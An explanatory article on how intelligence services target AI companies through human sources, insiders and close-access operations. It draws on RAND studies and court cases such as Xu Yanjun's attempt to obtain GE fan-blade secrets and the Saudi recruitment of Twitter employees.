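# Human intelligence and close-access operations against AI companies

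## Human sources, close access and what an AI company has to protect

Human intelligence is secret information, or access to it, that an intelligence service obtains through people and not through technical interception alone. A close-access operation requires someone or something to be physically near the target's devices, networks or rooms. States used both long before computers existed, mostly against other governments, armed forces and the firms that supply them. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are newer targets, and by late 2026 they were hiring counterintelligence staff to find and stop other services' spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,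 has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Hiring figures reflect how worried the companies are, and perhaps how fast they are growing, but they are poor evidence of how much spying goes on.

### Sources and the people who run them

*What is Intelligence?*, from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines human intelligence as any intelligence derived from human sources, and says that most of it comes from people who collect openly, such as military attachés. Only secret collection matters here, such as an engineer copying design documents for a foreign intelligence service. Intercepted phone calls and satellite photographs belong to other intelligence disciplines.

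A case officer is an intelligence service's employee who finds, recruits and directs sources. An embassy official who meets an engineer once a month, tells him which files are wanted and pays him for them is doing a case officer's job. A source is a person inside or near the target who supplies the service with information or access, like the engineer in that example. Films tend to call the officer an "agent", but professionals mostly use the word for the outsider: in the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions*, an agent works secretly under an intelligence organisation's direction without being its officer or employee. (An AI agent is something else again, a program that carries out tasks on its own.)

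According to the *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation of mainly US government definitions, a human source may pass on information "wittingly or unwittingly". A researcher who explains a training method to an investor over dinner becomes a source if the investor works for a foreign service, even if the researcher doesn't know it. A source also does not need to know any secrets. One Defense Department definition in the glossary includes people who help to place or service technical devices that could not succeed without their help. A cleaner with keys could qualify without understanding machine learning.

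A placed agent is a person already working for an intelligence service when they join the target organisation. For example, a service might recruit a student at university, support them through a doctorate and then steer them towards a job at an AI company. Intelligence services use the term "illegals" for officers or agents who live abroad with no visible tie to their service, often under a false identity. The FBI arrested ten Russian illegals in the United States in 2010, after investigating for more than ten years, and they pleaded guilty soon afterwards. An illegal who took a job at a target company would be a placed agent, but a placed agent can just as well apply under their own name, with real degrees and references.

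### Getting near the machine

The clearest public description of a close-access operation comes from charges that American prosecutors brought in October 2018 against seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for hacking anti-doping bodies and other organisations. The case has not produced a conviction, and the law presumes the officers innocent. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that the work began remotely, with false personas, malware and deceptive emails sent from Russia. When that failed to capture a login, or captured one without the necessary privileges, a team flew to the target's location, broke in through Wi-Fi, often a hotel's, and handed the access to colleagues in Russia. In Lausanne in September 2016, two of the officers allegedly used a conference hotel's Wi-Fi to reach the laptop of a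 senior Canadian anti-doping official, and others then used the stolen credentials to enter the network of the official's organisation in Canada.

An implant is hidden hardware or software that gives continuing access to a device or room without anyone having to stay there. OpenAI may have found a crude one. In October 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, describes the device as a $14 development board (a small bare computer for hobbyists and engineers), wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Bhutia, in *Espionage Comes For AI*, suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm. "Confirmed" is too strong, because as of mid-October there had been only an arrest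 and an accusation, which do not establish that the engineer planted the device or, if so, for whom. The allegation does illustrate how the categories combine. The engineer was an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge, and an insider can carry an implant past the front desk.

Ordinary hacking requires neither a human source nor close access. The attacker may be on another continent, exploiting a software flaw or a leaked password, and may never learn the name of anyone at the target.

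Social engineering is harder to separate from human intelligence, because it also works on people. It means deceiving someone into an action that lets an attacker in. Its most common form is phishing, which uses a message to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint attributed one phishing campaign to a group aligned with China. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The group needed to fool each target only long enough to get a login.

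*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), published in July 2026 by the American research organisation RAND, separates social engineering from human intelligence in its catalogue of attacks. It lists social engineering under credential theft. Its human intelligence category covers bribery, extortion, seduction, the placing of candidates, leverage over a whole organisation, former employees, and elicitation, which is drawing out sensitive information in conversation without the speaker noticing the purpose. The study does not apply this distinction consistently, since the scheme its researchers used to code their workshop notes puts social engineering under human intelligence. A workable test is what the attacker wants from the person. It is social engineering if the attacker wants a click or a password that a program will then use, and human intelligence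 if the attacker wants knowledge or help that only this person can give.

### What the company holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that have long since been exceeded. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing power at the time at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

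However, weights are large. Those of leading models had reached terabytes (trillions of bytes) by 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Moving that much data out of a company takes time and may set off alarms. Staff also rarely need to read the whole file, so a company can keep it on a few servers and let people use the model but not copy it.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include ways to design and train a model, improve it after its main training, run it more cheaply and get better answers from it. They exclude the weights, the raw data and anything already public. Algorithmic insights have great commercial value. The researchers cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold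 gain in efficiency each year.

Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them awkward to steal, but others fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal, so a company cannot assume that its most valuable insights are the hardest to take. The same training recipe may also exist as code on a laptop, in a design document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of the three. The experts also stressed the value of knowing what does not work. A list of a company's failed experiments would save a competitor from repeating them, though much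 of that list may never have been written down.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing their own research. A stolen insight does not come with a model, but it improves every model the thief later builds. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge certain insights to be in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before publication could have made any language model they trained afterwards far more usable.

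That advantage depends on the thief and on timing. A training recipe is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them. An insight loses its value once others find it independently or something better replaces it, which may take weeks or years. Stolen weights also lose value, because the model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft while its rivals improve. Weights and methods are not completely separate either, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

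A company has other things worth taking. Its plans (what it will release and when, whom it is negotiating with, where it will build) may be discussed in meetings before anyone writes them down, which is one reason to bug an executive conference room. Credentials are valuable because one set of passwords or encryption keys may give access to several systems that hold insights. Hardware can be stolen or tampered with. A missing laptop is soon noticed, but if an intruder alters one and puts it back, the owner may keep using it without knowing that the intruder is using it too.

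### A scale for attackers

How much of this an attacker can reach depends on his resources. RAND's 2024 study therefore sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 study uses the same scale. Each level covers operations up to roughly what the people listed for it in the table could do with the time and money shown.

| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
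|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
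| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The levels rank operations, not countries. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few that the most capable states give top priority. The same government might spend $10 million on one company and $10,000 on another. Each budget covers a single operation and excludes what the state has already spent on training schools, tools and arrangements with telephone networks, so a new operation costs it far less than it would cost anyone starting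 from nothing.

Up to OC3, the outside attackers are specialists in information security. The teams defined at OC4 and OC5 also include professionals in human intelligence gathering and physical operations, so a defender who considers only hackers has planned for only part of the threat at those levels. RAND also put a disgruntled employee at OC3, alongside a criminal syndicate, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the employee has far less money and far more access. A senior researcher acting alone may therefore reach things that a well-funded outside team cannot.

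The scale is based on the judgement of experts, and they have the least evidence for its upper end. Those whom RAND interviewed for the 2024 study agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Three of the 20 specialists who took part in the 2026 study had expertise in human intelligence attacks. The workshop participants consistently rated human intelligence the most pressing threat to insights, but this rating is informed opinion rather than a count of thefts.

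A state also has reason to prefer remote hacking, because the hackers can stay at home. When four GRU officers travelled to The Hague in April 2018, allegedly to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons through its Wi-Fi, Dutch military intelligence interrupted them and they abandoned their equipment in the boot of a rental car. According to the Department of Justice, data from the equipment linked it to the Lausanne hotel and to another in Kuala Lumpur, so the failure in The Hague exposed operations elsewhere. Much of what an AI company knows is also in code, documents and messages that a hacker might reach remotely. To justify the added risk of using human sources or close access, a service would have to expect something it could not get by computer alone, such as a login that phishing could not capture, a conversation that nobody recorded or access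 to a machine with no internet connection.

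## Recruiting an employee: from first contact to paid source

Intelligence services seldom begin by asking an employee for secrets. James Olson, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence, told an American jury in 2021 that every service recruits by the same step-by-step process, which he called the recruitment cycle. He was testifying at the trial of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), and the Sixth Circuit quoted his testimony in its appeal ruling, *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). Services divide the cycle in different ways, but a case officer generally has to find someone with access, assess them, build a relationship, ask for something harmless, ask for something secret and then keep the secrets coming.

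### The recruitment sequence

The service starts by identifying what it lacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of Xu, he and his colleagues worked out which aviation technology Chinese institutions wanted, then looked for engineers at foreign companies who understood it. Networking profiles, conference programmes and the author lists of papers often show who knows what. The employer can notice almost nothing at this stage, because the officer only reads public pages and the employee receives at most a polite message from a stranger. A company might spot a pattern if several employees reported similar messages, but few people think one is worth reporting.

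Next the officer needs to know what the person has access to and why they might help. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States, had instructions to find out whether people were unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. A genuine client has little use for this information. An employee might notice that the conversation keeps returning to their debts, their grievances or their colleagues' work, although friends ask about these things too. The employer will normally learn of these conversations only if the employee reports them.

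The recruiter builds the relationship through meals, favours, paid travel and interest in the employee's work, which few outsiders understand. Company rules start to matter at this stage, because an employer can require staff to declare gifts, outside work and trips that someone else pays for. This gives an honest employee a reason to mention the new acquaintance early. It won't stop someone determined to hide a gift, but a concealed trip is itself a warning sign.

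The officer usually starts by asking for something the person could give to anyone, such as a lecture, a CV or a short report on a public subject. This gets the person used to supplying things, gives the officer an excuse to pay, and shows whether the person tells their employer. Generous pay is weak evidence of espionage, since legitimate research firms also pay specialists well for an hour's conversation.

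Elicitation often happens around such a request, in ordinary conversation. Suppose a dinner guest estimates how many chips a company used to train its latest model, and his number is far too low. An engineer from the company corrects him. The guest has learned something valuable without asking a question, and the engineer may never think of it again. Elicitation works because experts like to be accurate and to talk about their work. Speakers are most likely to notice it when the conversation moves from the subject in general to how their own employer does it. The conversation leaves no record on the employer's computers, and an intelligence officer who learns enough this way may never need to recruit the engineer.

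A request for secrets tends to go only slightly further than earlier requests, but the signs become clearer. The contact asks for a document when an explanation used to be enough, advises against using company email, or suggests meeting away from colleagues. If the employer looks, it can now also find downloads that a project doesn't require or searches of records unrelated to the person's job, though a method the employee has memorized leaves no such record.

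Handling is the management of a source who has started to deliver. The officer passes on new questions, arranges payment and contact, and checks that the source is still reliable. Because these activities are repeated, they leave traces in travel bookings, bank accounts and access logs. Handling is also the hardest stage for the employee to leave. They have taken money and broken rules, so reporting the contact means reporting themselves, and the service may use that against them.

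### Xu Yanjun and the GE engineer

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in the Jiangsu provincial bureau that gathers science and technology intelligence. Between 2013 and 2018 he and his colleagues invited many experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, and paid them a fee and their travel costs. Their targets worked at firms including Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran. Chinese specialists met Xu before each visit to learn what technology he was after. They then met the visitor and afterwards judged what the information was worth and whether to ask for more. Xu usually called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. In a message from December 2013 he reminded a colleague that the "customer" did not know who they were.

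In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, who said he ran the international exchange office at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Zheng specialised in fan blades made from composite materials, which are lighter and more durable than metal ones. GE was then the only company making both the blades and their casings from composites, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement in the case. Zheng agreed to lecture during a trip to see his family. He warned Chen that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five proprietary, export-controlled training files to his personal computer without permission.

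Zheng gave the talk on 2 June 2017, had meals with "Qu Hui" before and after it, and received $3,500 for the lecture and his expenses. The presentation included details of GE engines, and one slide carried the company's logo. Afterwards he asked the university to delete every copy and sent a version with some of the content removed. He seems to have realised he had gone too far, but he could not check whether the copies were deleted.

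The FBI then began to investigate the trip. The appeal judges did not explain what had drawn its attention, which would have been useful to know because detection at this stage is the hard part. Agents interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate. He later signed an agreement that spared him prosecution. From the time he agreed to cooperate, he wrote to Xu and Chen at the FBI's direction. What happened next is therefore strong evidence of what Xu wanted, but not of how far Zheng would have gone on his own.

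Xu's requests escalated over about two months. On 8 January 2018 he told Zheng he would ask a research department which technology it wanted. Two weeks later he said the subject was the specification and design process for engine systems. When Zheng said that GE's computers might block the email, Xu replied that it might be inappropriate to send it from the company. On 3 February Zheng sent an extract from a GE presentation about how to contain a broken fan blade, marked with GE's proprietary warning. Xu replied the next day with a list of technical questions about composite blades and casings. Zheng pointed out that some of them touched on commercial secrets, and Xu said they would discuss it in person.

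Xu then asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop and explained how to make one. Zheng sent a list with all the sensitive entries removed, which Hull notes GE had approved. Xu called the contents "pretty good stuff". He asked Zheng to bring the laptop to Europe, and later asked whether the files could be copied to a portable drive beforehand. He said there was no need to rush, since this would not be their last deal. Olson told the jury that the request for the laptop marked the start of the "producing stage", when an officer expects a recruit to deliver.

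American agents could not reach Xu in China, but a meeting in Europe gave the FBI an opportunity to have him arrested. Zheng had told Xu that GE was sending him to Europe and that he could not come to China that spring, so Xu proposed meeting at a coffee shop in Belgium, where other GE employees would not see them. Xu travelled to the meeting on 1 April 2018, and Belgian police arrested him and an MSS colleague at the FBI's request.

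He was carrying blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. The police also found photographs of Zheng and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten note with questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. The two men had four phones between them. Someone wiped one remotely soon after the arrest, but the others held messages about Xu's intelligence work and his attempts to obtain trade secrets.

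At trial Xu maintained that he had wanted only public information, but the jury convicted him on all four counts of conspiracy and attempt. The Sixth Circuit judges later observed that he would not have needed an alias, a cover story in Europe or a meeting place hidden from Zheng's co-workers to get public information. In November 2022 the trial judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. Zheng had received $3,500, while the judge estimated the loss Xu had intended at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year.

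The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024, but Xu was free within three months. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that President Biden granted clemency to him and two other Chinese nationals to secure the release of three Americans imprisoned in China. Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39* dates the decision to 22 November 2024. Beijing did not name the people returned, but said that at least three were Chinese citizens held for "political purposes", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Xu served roughly six and a half years, counting from his arrest. The operation failed because an engineer cooperated and Xu left China. An MSS officer who conducted the same correspondence from China would have been much harder to arrest.

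### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia did not need false names to approach Twitter staff. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed the company's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, so helping Saudi officials was part of his job. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One visitor was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who later became crown prince. Binasaker asked for help getting the prince's account verified, which was an ordinary request. He also began phoning Abouammo.

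When the two met in London that December, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), Abouammo soon began looking up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which can help to locate a user). He kept checking the account until February 2015 and also looked up a second critic's details. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Two more payments of $100,000 followed in July 2015 and January 2016, after Abouammo had left Twitter.

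Investigators never recovered the messages in which Abouammo would have passed on the users' details. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence he did so, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence. The lookups, the encrypted conversations and the first payment all happened between December 2014 and February 2015. Abouammo admitted to the FBI that he had looked up the @mujtahidd account but denied sharing what he saw. He also told the agents that the watch was worth about $500, and he wrote a false invoice while they waited downstairs.

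The allegations against a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, concern far more accounts. In *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn statement, Wu (2019) alleges that Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, acted as go-between. Almutairi telephoned Alzabarah in February 2015, had dinner with him and received his CV. In May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours, telling his wife that the prince's office had asked him to come. Within a week of returning he allegedly began opening users' private data, and by November he had viewed the data of more than 6,000 users. Saudi police also asked Twitter for the details of at least 33 of these users through its emergency procedure. On 29 May he viewed two accounts, and the police requests for both came later that day. On 6 June he looked up four accounts, and later that day the Saudi official saved a note about the same four,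 with details such as an IP address and the phone used for one of them.

Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep a website running. Neither his job nor Abouammo's required access to users' private details. Twitter told staff to report any gift worth more than $100 and prohibited outside work that created a conflict of interest. It also had records of who had opened which account, but it seems to have had no check that compared unusual lookups with the duties of the person making them. According to a New York Times article that the Ninth Circuit judges summarised, an outsider alerted Twitter in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. The company questioned him, and he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family. Twitter tightened access to user data that December.

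American prosecutors charged Alzabarah and Almutairi with acting as unregistered Saudi agents, and those charges remain accusations. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five others. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 the appeal court upheld all the convictions he had challenged but ordered a new sentencing. On 11 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) that prosecutors had tried the false-invoice charge in the wrong place, San Francisco instead of Seattle, where he wrote the invoice. The ruling concerned only that charge, and the case went back to the appeal court.

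### Recruiters who are not recruiters

An intelligence officer who approaches strangers online can try hundreds with little effort and from the safety of his own country. In February 2017, Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in Virginia who was in debt, received a LinkedIn message from a man posing as a headhunter. This contact led him to a supposed researcher at a Shanghai academy. Mallory travelled to Shanghai twice that spring, collected a total of $25,000 and came home with a phone adapted for secret messages, which he used to send classified material. In one message he wrote that the other man wanted information and he wanted to be paid.

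Several things gave him away. Customs officers in Chicago found $16,500 in undeclared cash in his luggage. He then told the CIA about his new contacts, apparently to give his own version first. When he showed the phone to the FBI, it displayed messages he had expected to stay hidden. A jury convicted him in 2018 of conspiring to pass defence information to China, and in 2019 he received 20 years in prison.

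Yeo was first the target of such an approach himself. In 2015 he gave a talk in Beijing on South-East Asian politics, and people who said they worked for Chinese think tanks offered to pay him for reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives, but he kept working for them. In 2018, acting on their instructions, he advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs. By his account, about 90% came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. LinkedIn kept suggesting more people to contact, and he checked the suggestions almost every day.

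Yeo asked the promising ones to write reports, which he told them were for clients in Asia. One, a US Army officer working at the Pentagon, received at least $2,000 for a paper on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo also asked a State Department employee who was dissatisfied at work and a civilian on the F-35 fighter programme who had confided that he had money problems. American agents stopped Yeo at an airport in November 2019, and he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 months.

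In *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a joint bulletin of 3 June 2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese military intelligence poses as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms to advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. The sites it uses include LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, according to ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel via fake job ads*. *Transnational repression* (2026), by the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, describes how the fake recruiter holds an interview, commissions reports and moves the conversation to a platform he calls more secure. Payment can run from hundreds to thousands of dollars, sometimes in cryptocurrency.

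Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) notes that China's government has repeatedly dismissed such claims as fabrication and slander. The bulletin comes from rival services and has not been tested in court, but the pattern it describes matches what Yeo admitted six years earlier, including the consultancy and the paid reports.

The agencies' warning was meant mainly for government and military staff, but it extends to anyone with privileged information. AI researchers may be easier to approach than officials. Recruiters write to them constantly and investors pay for their opinions, so a false offer doesn't stand out. The useful warning signs come after the first message: a client whose business nobody can verify, a move to another messaging service, and questions that shift from the field to the researcher's employer.

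### Whom the source believes they serve

In false flag recruitment, the recruiter pretends to be someone else so that the recruit does not know whom they serve. The people who wrote reports for Yeo thought the reports were for a client in Asia. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) describes "cover companies" that claim to be outside China, which would also hide whom a recruit serves. Xu hid his ministry but not his country, so Zheng knew that he was dealing with Chinese institutions. Binasaker hid neither, and Abouammo knew that he was helping people close to the Saudi royal family.

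Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, point out that a source may not know whom they are working for. This makes loyalty a weaker protection, because it only stops people who realise they are being asked to help a foreign government. A researcher who would never knowingly do so might gladly advise a start-up, a pension fund or a charity that studies AI risks. An intelligence service can choose a false identity to suit the target, and can even claim to represent a country or cause the target admires. Background checks that look for ties to a rival state will not find such a person, who may have no such ties and fully intend to be loyal.

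An engineer who gives a "consultancy" his employer's unpublished training code may not know that he is helping a state, but he knows that he is betraying his employer. False flag recruitment therefore overcomes loyalty to a country more completely than loyalty to a company, and it works best while the requests still look innocent. Requests for algorithmic insights can go quite far before they look suspicious, because a valuable insight may fit into a few sentences of apparently general advice. Employers can get some protection by requiring staff to clear paid outside advice in advance, whoever the client claims to be. Staff can follow this rule without having to work out whether the client is a spy.

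### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

Intelligence officers traditionally sort sources' motives under these four headings. Compromise means that the service has something to hold over the person. Every case here involved money, but money explains some of them much better than others. Mallory said it was his motive, and it largely explains why Abouammo, who accepted $300,000 and a watch, cooperated. It is a weaker explanation for Zheng, because $3,500 including expenses is not much for a specialist engineer to risk his career for. The invitation also offered him an audience at one of China's leading engineering universities during a trip he already wanted to make. He never stood trial, so no court had to decide why he went.

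Ideology is harder to identify as a motive. Abouammo wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil my brother", which might express conviction or might be what he thought a generous patron wanted to read. Alzabarah had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, and a summons from the prince's office could have appealed to both his patriotism and his vanity. Yet Wu also cites a note on his phone about whether an announced reward "applies to us", which she took to be a question about payment. If the accusation is true, patriotism, vanity and money may all have motivated him.

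None of these recruitments began with blackmail, and any pressure came later. Abouammo told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts, but he had an obvious interest in saying so and kept taking their money after he left.

The list is weakest on people who don't know they are sources. It was made to explain why someone betrays a trust, but some of those who wrote for Yeo may have thought they were just earning a little extra from a dull report. Their money troubles help explain why they accepted the work, but not why they would help China, because they had never decided to. Prosecuted cases may also make money look more important than it is, because flattery is less likely than a bank transfer to leave evidence. The list is hard for employers to use because debt, ambition and a liking for praise are common among people who will never spy for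 anyone. Abouammo's undeclared $42,000 watch and a series of lookups his job did not require set him apart from his colleagues more than his motives did.

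## Coercion and seduction

An employee can turn down an inducement such as a consultancy fee and be no worse off, whereas coercion threatens something the person already has, such as a job, a passport or a brother's freedom. Persuasion can turn into coercion within the same relationship. For example, a host might pay an employee to lecture abroad, then hint that the employer would disapprove if it found out.

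### Four kinds of pressure

A state can threaten a person's relatives only if it can reach them. One of the best-documented examples is from Fox Hunt, a campaign China began in 2014 to bring home people it accuses of corruption. Its targets included a former Wuhan official living in New Jersey. In 2017 his pursuers flew his elderly father over from China to warn him of what would happen to the family if he stayed. The next year two men left a note at his door promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men in 2023 for their parts in the campaign. The pursuers wanted the official to return to China, but a state could use the same threat to demand documents.

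An exit ban stops someone from leaving a country, often without a charge or an end date. In 2018 China barred two young Americans, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from going home, and the family said this was to make their father, a fugitive banker, return. The ban lasted about three years, and he did not come back. Detention puts pressure on the prisoner directly. Kylie Moore-Gilbert, an Australian academic imprisoned in Iran, wrote in smuggled letters that she had rejected an offer to work for the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence branch. Iran freed her in a prisoner exchange in November 2020.

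Intelligence services can exploit a person's debt or legal trouble by threatening to make it worse or offering relief. Estonia's security service has described how Russia's FSB catches smugglers at the border and recruits them in return for leniency. Democracies face similar accusations. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Muslim men to seek damages from FBI agents who, they alleged, had kept them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants. The court did not decide whether the allegation was true. Services more often exploit debt by offering money, as with the former CIA officer Kevin Mallory, than by making threats.

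A service can also create leverage by drawing the target into an offence. In 1954 the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, at a sex party it had arranged. Sex between men was a crime in Britain, and the KGB used the pictures to blackmail him into spying. A recruiter could similarly blackmail an engineer who had accepted an undeclared payment for a harmless report.

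### Exiles and engineers

Extensive evidence shows that states coerce exiles. For its *China Targets* investigation (2025), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. About half said that officials had intimidated their relatives at home. Uyghurs abroad told Amnesty International that officials had pressed them to inform on other exiles (*Nowhere Feels Safe*, 2020). These are mostly the victims' own accounts, but they come from many countries and agree with the court evidence from New Jersey.

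Much less is documented about the coercion of engineers. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), a study for the U.S. Defense Department, covers 209 people, and coercion is among the rarest of their motives. But most of them worked for the government or the armed forces, and many had no close family within reach of the state they spied for. Engineers who gave in to a threat also have strong reasons to keep quiet about it, whereas exiled activists have reasons to speak publicly. Coercion of engineers may therefore be more common than the few proven cases suggest.

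William Sebold's case is an old but close parallel. Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in aircraft plants, visited his mother in Germany in 1939. German intelligence pressed him to spy in the United States, and he agreed because he feared for his relatives. He then reported this to the American consulate in Cologne. The FBI ran him as a double agent, and the operation led to the conviction of 33 German spies.

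### What China's intelligence law requires

People who believe that Beijing can make any Chinese citizen spy usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call for that help, and the Chinese verb it uses can mean either "request" or "demand". Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime. The law does not specify whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction.

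Murray Scot Tanner argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) that the law turned a duty to help defend against foreign spies into a duty to help China's own spies. Chinese leaders have denied this, and in 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that critics put too much weight on the law's wording, because the state's power over people does not come from this statute.

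Daum is more convincing about individuals. Fox Hunt began three years before the law, and flying an elderly man to New Jersey did not require Article 7. The text does suggest that a citizen who refused a demand would have little legal protection. It does not show how many people receive demands, and the secrecy clause would help hide the cases. Nationality is also not a good measure of exposure. An American citizen with parents in Wuhan may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto.

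### Seduction as a route to lasting access

An intelligence service can exploit a sexual or romantic relationship without blackmail. The relationship provides a reason for daily contact and questions about work, and the target may want to keep it secret for private reasons. East Germany's foreign intelligence service specialised in this method. In 1968, one of its men began a relationship with Gabriele Gast, a West German student. She later joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became a senior analyst and passed secrets to the East until her arrest in 1990.

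In more recent convictions, what the target gave away is better established than who was behind the seduction. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the U.S. Pacific Command in Hawaii, admitted in 2014 to giving classified information to a much younger Chinese woman he was in a relationship with. The case did not establish that she worked for an intelligence service. Mariam Thompson, a linguist working for the American military in Iraq, admitted passing the identities of secret American informants to a man she hoped to marry, who she believed would share them with Hezbollah. She was sentenced to 23 years in prison in 2021.

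The target can also be the source's own handler. The FBI recruited Katrina Leung, a California businesswoman, in the early 1980s to inform on China, and two of its agents had affairs with her. *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) reports that FBI officials learned over the years of several incidents suggesting that she was giving classified information to Beijing. One of the two agents was her handler for 18 years, and the affair gave him personal reasons not to look too closely. Prosecutors charged her in 2003, but the case collapsed and she pleaded guilty only to lesser offences, so no court found that she had spied for China.

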